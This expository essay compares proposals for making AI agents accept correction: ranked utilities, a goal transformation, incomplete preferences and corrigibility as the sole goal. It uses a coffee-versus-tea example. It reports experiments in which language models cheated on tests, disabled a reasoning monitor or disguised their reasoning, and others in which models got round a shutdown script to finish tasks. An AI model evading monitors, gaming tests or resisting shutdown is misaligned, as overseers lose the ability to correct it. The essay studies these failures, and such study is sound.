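An assistant that must weigh Alice's successive wishes will sometimes get the balance wrong, and she will then want to correct it. In the off-switch game, an agent accepts correction because it is unsure what its principal wants. An agent that is certain but wrong doesn't have this reason, so several researchers have looked for designs that accept correction for other reasons.

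One case can test them all. An agent is certain that its principal wants coffee. The principal has switched to tea and tries to correct the agent. If each design works as intended, the results are:

| Design | Does it accept the correction? | Does it keep the principal able to correct it? | Does it then make tea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks deference above its task | Yes, if the correction is a veto or a shutdown | Yes | Only if someone rewrites its task |
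| Has a goal rebuilt so that updates cost it nothing | Yes, through an approved channel | Usually, but it may block the channel if this is free or helps with its task | Yes, if the update contains the new goal |
| Has no preference about how long it runs | Yes for a shutdown, perhaps not for a change of goal | It won't pay to disable the switch, but has no reason to repair it | No, a replacement has to |
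| Has corrigibility as its only goal | Yes | Yes | Yes, when told to |

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi's agent has five separate utilities, each with its own weight. From heaviest to lightest, they are:

- *Deference.* The agent scores +1 for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
- *Switch access.* It loses points if it changes the chance that the off switch will work.
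- *Truthfulness.* It scores +1 if everything it says is true, and −1 otherwise.
- *Caution.* It loses points for changing how well various other goals could be achieved, compared with doing nothing.
- *The task.* This is worth between −B and B.

The weights must be far enough apart that the lighter utilities together can't outweigh a heavier one. Suppose B is 10, the smallest possible caution penalty is 0.5, and the weights are 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1. (These numbers are illustrative but meet Nayebi's conditions.) If the agent makes coffee without asking, its deference score is 2 lower than if it had proposed coffee, so it loses 200 points. It could gain at most 120 from truthfulness, 50 from caution and 20 from the task, or 190 in total. So it asks first, however sure it is about the coffee, and it stops if the principal says no.

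Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in a single round behaves like this, whatever each side knows and however often the principal makes mistakes. But the agent obeys a mistaken veto as readily as a sensible one. It also asks permission for everything, because the deference score rewards waiting in every round.

The veto stops today's coffee, but the agent will propose coffee again tomorrow. Nayebi also proves that the principal benefits on average, in the sense that the task's expected value is at least zero, provided that they veto everything worse than a shutdown and that shutting down does no harm. That value could be exactly zero for a tea drinker who has to turn down coffee every morning.

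Someone has to change the task to get tea. One measure Nayebi suggests for the caution score is whether the agent's utilities and weights have stayed the same. By that measure, the agent loses no points if the principal installs a new goal that they would have installed anyway, but it could lose points for asking "Have you gone off coffee?" if the question prompts the change.

Nayebi keeps the utilities separate because of a proof that no single reward function can satisfy Soares and colleagues' five conditions in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, a shutdown earns zero forever, some catastrophes earn a little, and the agent can rewrite its own reward to a constant more than twice as large as anything it could otherwise earn. But the weighted total of the five utilities is also a single number, so an agent that could rewrite it might have the same incentive to do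 so. To prevent this, Nayebi proposes writing the utilities directly into the agent's code.

### How much error the ranking tolerates

The agent would probably have to learn some of these utilities from data, and would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi shows that the probability of failure in a single round is at most C · ε, where ε is the agent's planning error plus four times the error in its learned total, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, C is 0.32, so if ε is 0.3, the probability of failure could be up to 9.6%. To guarantee a probability below 1%, ε would have to be about 0.03, while the total score ranges over several hundred points.

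The theorem for many rounds has a much stricter condition. Each of three safety margins must be larger than

2 · B_max · γ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and B_max is the sum of the first four weights plus B times the fifth. The third margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, while B_max is always more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means that γ must be below 1/9, far below the usual values. With γ this low, the bound on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra round, unless the agent makes no errors at all. An agent outside these limits could still be corrigible, but the theorem doesn't show that it would be.

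Nayebi also considers what happens if an attacker rewrites the agent, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever finishes running. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. Someone could build an agent that runs an arbitrary program and disables its off switch only if the program finishes, so a method for predicting whether the agent will misbehave would also solve the halting problem.

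It may still be possible to verify particular agents. An auditor can also check whether an agent is safe for a limited number of steps without learning anything else about it. But an agent that passes a check of 1,000 steps could still misbehave on the next step.

Nayebi argues that the framework leaves an ordinary machine-learning problem, which is to collect enough data to learn the five utilities accurately. That is an advantage over having to learn everything a person values. However, the agent's safety still depends on how accurately it learns concepts such as what counts as disabling a switch.

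### Rebuilding the goal so that updates cost nothing

The off-switch argument only works for an agent that is already trying to do what its principal wants. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from almost any goal, including a wrong one, and rebuilds it in four steps:

1. The agent gets the ability to refuse updates to its goal at no cost. It then has no reason to pay for another way of preventing them, such as hiding the controls.
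2. Its reward for an action becomes the total it would expect under the old goal if it took that action and refused all updates. It gets this reward whether or not it actually refuses.
3. It gets a small bonus for accepting updates.
4. It considers only the reward for its present choice, which it receives before carrying the choice out.

Suppose the agent expects to make coffee on ten mornings, each worth 1 by its old goal. After the first coffee, the principal will send an update that makes tea the goal. The agent could instead spend the first morning hiding the settings panel, so that the update never arrives. With a bonus of 0.1, its options are:

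| The agent's choice | Value by the old goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Make coffee, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Make coffee, accept updates | 1 | 10.1 |
| Hide the panel, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Hide the panel, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

An agent with the old goal and no way to refuse would hide the panel, since 9 is more than 1. The transformed agent makes coffee and accepts the update. It considers only its present reward, but that reward is a forecast of long-term results, so it can still carry out long plans.

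Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible if the old goal placed no intrinsic value on its own survival. Corrigible here means that the agent's best actions would be the same if approved updates had no effect on its goal. The agent also performs as well on the old goal as before, up to the first request for an update. This result assumes that the consequences of an action don't depend on which goal the agent has. Hudson thinks people would in fact cooperate more with a corrigible agent, which would make it perform better.

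The agent then makes tea, because the update replaces its goal. Hudson lists a change in what people want as one of the three main reasons for updating an agent, along with mistakes in specifying a goal and mistakes in learning it. But the principal has to notice the need for an update and send it. The new goal must also be transformed, or the agent will have a reason to resist the next update. A further extension penalizes the agent for building incorrigible agents, but this assumes that the designers know which actions would create such agents.

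### What the transformation leaves open

The transformed agent has no reason to give up anything to block an update. Hudson acknowledges that this doesn't rule out blocking one when the agent loses nothing by doing so, and so recommends ensuring that the agent would have to give up at least a little to disrupt the update channel. The agent may also block updates as a side effect. If the quickest way to make coffee is to unplug the settings panel and use its socket for the kettle, the agent will do that, because the transformation keeps the old goal's ranking of actions. For the same reason, if the old goal gave the agent a reason to get the principal to love coffee, the new one does too.

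Hudson tested the idea on three language models. Each had to write code for tests that it could pass only by cheating. The researchers told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found that they intended to cheat. In the third condition, the prompt described the model's goal as the transformed version of passing the tests. The averages were:

| Instructions to the model | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise its reasoning |
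|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | – | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests; told that it can disable the monitor | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Transformed goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The models cheated as much as before but almost stopped trying to avoid being caught. The design is meant to produce this result, which shows that corrigibility implies little about an agent's other behaviour. The researchers only described the goal to the models, so the experiment measures how well the models followed a description, not what they would do if trained on such a goal.

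Hudson trained agents in two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to leave an approved shutdown signal working while disabling an unapproved one. The transformation usually produced this behaviour, and the other training methods almost never did. In the second, a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation overall, but it led agents to ignore nearby ripe fruit and look for fruit that would trigger an update.

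An agent that accepts approved updates will also accept bad ones, so whoever controls the update channel could turn a beneficial agent to their own purposes. Hudson replies that society must decide who may send updates and what updates they may send, through company commitments, regulation or oversight bodies. Hudson also acknowledges that an agent can do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

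### No preference about when it stops

The philosopher Elliott Thornley takes a different approach, which Thorstad explains and criticizes. Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent will try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers the expected outcome of staying on, and will try to cause one if it prefers the expected outcome of shutting down. One way to avoid both behaviors is to design an agent that has neither preference.

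Thornley therefore proposes an agent with *incomplete preferences*, which has a preference between two possible futures only if it runs for the same length of time in both. For example, it prefers ten mornings of good coffee to ten of bad coffee, but has no preference between running for ten mornings and running for two.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An indifferent agent prefers whichever option improves slightly, which is why a gain of 0.01 led Carey's agent to bypass its off switch. Thornley's agent would still have no preference between ten mornings and two if one of them were made slightly better, so it has no reason to give up anything to change when it shuts down.

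Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to behave this way. The agents collected coins and could press a button to run for longer. Training rewarded them for choosing at random between a short run and a long one, and for collecting as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that choosing between short and long runs at random makes the agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent will choose the long run and collect 100, while one that chooses at random will collect 50.5 on average. The random agent still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because the score compares its result only with the best possible for a run of the same length. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference between their measure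 and ordinary usefulness, and reads them as giving up some competence to get the right shutdown behaviour.

Whether this drawback is acceptable depends partly on how often agents would otherwise resist. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which three of 13 leading models, all from 2025, got round a shutdown script 88% to 95% of the time to finish a set of maths problems. A request to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that telling three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen eliminated the resistance. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance may have come from unclear instructions. But the experiments had trivial stakes, so they are also weak evidence about what agents would do with more to lose.

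Thorstad adds that an urgent request to shut down should convince an agent that carrying on might be disastrous. That may well be true of an agent that cares about people and is open to changing its mind. But it wouldn't convince the coffee agent, which is certain of its goal and treats the request as a mistake.

Incomplete preferences help with that agent only if the correction is a shutdown. Suppose the principal instead changes the agent's goal to tea and leaves it running. Ten mornings with the old goal are the same length as ten with the new one, so the agent can prefer to keep the old goal and has a reason to resist the change. Hudson points out that a goal update can be seen as shutting down one agent and starting another. If the designers count running time that way, the original agent has no reason to resist, but the agent that makes the tea then counts as a new one.

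Hudson also argues that Thornley's approach does not ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. When it compares long futures, it considers only those in which the command has failed. It may therefore keep preparing for a time when it will almost certainly have been shut down.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

All of these designs give the agent a task and then try to stop the task from interfering with correction. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) instead propose making the agent's overriding objective to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it, with no separate task. The agent would make coffee only because someone had asked for it. If that person then asked for tea, ignoring the request would reduce their control over the agent.

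Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, argues in an interview on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that combining corrigibility with another goal is fragile, because the other goal gives the agent reasons to resist correction. An agent that also aims to cure cancer, for example, would cure less of it if it were switched off. If corrigibility is the agent's only goal, correction has no other goal to interfere with.

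As well as accepting correction, such an agent should point out its possible mistakes, prefer actions that people can reverse, and avoid changing the judgement they use to correct it. In one of Harms's stories, an agent's principal gets drunk every Friday. The agent has a drug that would remove his desire for alcohol, and predicts that he would be glad afterwards if it gave him the drug secretly. Instead, it offers him the drug openly and accepts his refusal. The assistant that soothed away Alice's worries about her health would fail this standard, even though she was satisfied afterwards.

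Harms uses another case to distinguish corrigibility from serving a person's preferences. On Monday, a person hopes to want to exercise on Tuesday, but distrusts being changed. An agent that serves the person's Monday preferences might manipulate them into wanting to exercise. A corrigible agent would not, because manipulating the person would tamper with the judgement that is supposed to control the agent.

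The person's wish not to be changed is also one of Monday's preferences, but an agent that serves those preferences has to weigh this wish against the others. If wanting to exercise is worth 10 to the person and being manipulated is worth −4, the agent should manipulate them, but if being manipulated is worth −12, it shouldn't. An agent that misjudges these numbers could therefore manipulate someone while believing it is respecting their wishes.

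An agent that only follows instructions does nothing if the person says nothing on Monday. If the person says "make me want to exercise", it does so, and on Tuesday they may no longer want to tell it to stop. Harms's agent would treat such an order with great caution. In another of the stories, it repeatedly checks that its principal understands the risks of an order before carrying it out.

### Can anyone build it?

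Unlike Nayebi and Hudson, Harms has no theorem showing that the design works. Harms's overview, *0. CAST*, claims that the intuitive idea of corrigibility leads directly to a mathematical measure of it. But Harms later reported a serious flaw in the mathematics. An agent that maximized the measure could end up doing whatever people with typical values would most object to, including making itself incorrigible.

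The proposal therefore depends on training an agent that is roughly corrigible and then improving it. If such an agent wants to help people fix its faults, it may help make itself more corrigible. But *0. CAST* also argues that corrigibility may be unnatural for a capable agent, so that small departures from it grow. Harms doesn't know which effect would be stronger. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen, who also worked on alignment at MIRI, doubts that the approach would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early attempt.

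An agent whose only goal is corrigibility also has no values of its own to limit what it does for its principal. *0. CAST* warns that such an agent would be extremely vulnerable to misuse, and that only wise representatives should control a superintelligent one. Harms told Wiblin that the plan is "extremely dangerous" and that slowing AI development would be much wiser if it were possible, and defends the plan only as a way to improve the odds if development continues.

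### Learning the goal and guaranteeing the correction separately

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes an agent that learns what its principal wants, as in an assistance game, but gives an instruction to shut down strict priority over everything it has learned. Such an agent could notice the switch to tea without being told, and the principal could still stop it when it gets this wrong.

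Simpler ways of combining the two fail. Suppose shutting down is always worth 5 to the agent. If its task is worth 3, it shuts down without being asked, and if the task is worth 10, it refuses when asked. Awarding the 5 points only after a request stops the agent from shutting down unasked, but it still refuses when the task is worth 10. The paper solves this by making obeying the request infinitely more important than the task. Nayebi gets the same effect with finite weights, because the value of the task has an upper limit.

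The paper also recommends letting people say that they can't compare two options. If the agent forces them to choose, they may choose differently each time, and it will conclude that they are unreliable. In the off-switch game, that would give it less reason to defer to them.

Hudson's transformation could also serve as the guarantee, since it works on almost any goal, including one the agent is still learning. Hudson suggests using the old goal to cover what the transformation doesn't, such as keeping people well enough informed to know when to ask for a shutdown. Thornley has suggested pairing incomplete preferences with training the agent to prefer corrigible behaviour when comparing futures of the same length. If that training failed, the agent would still have no reason to give anything up to avoid a shutdown.

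Harms's argument counts against most of these combinations, because the learned goal is a second goal that correction can frustrate. A strict ranking solves this in principle, since the second goal can never take priority. But Nayebi's bounds show that even small errors could matter when the ranking is learned. Harms would instead have the agent learn a person's tastes only as part of following instructions.

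Even if the ranking were perfect, the agent would still have to draw the right conclusion from being stopped. Suppose it is certain that the principal wants coffee, and the principal vetoes a cup. It will obey, but if it interprets the veto as a slip, it will propose coffee again the next morning. The ranking also wouldn't prevent it from spending the evening praising coffee. Nayebi's truthfulness score would penalize lies, but the agent could praise coffee without lying.
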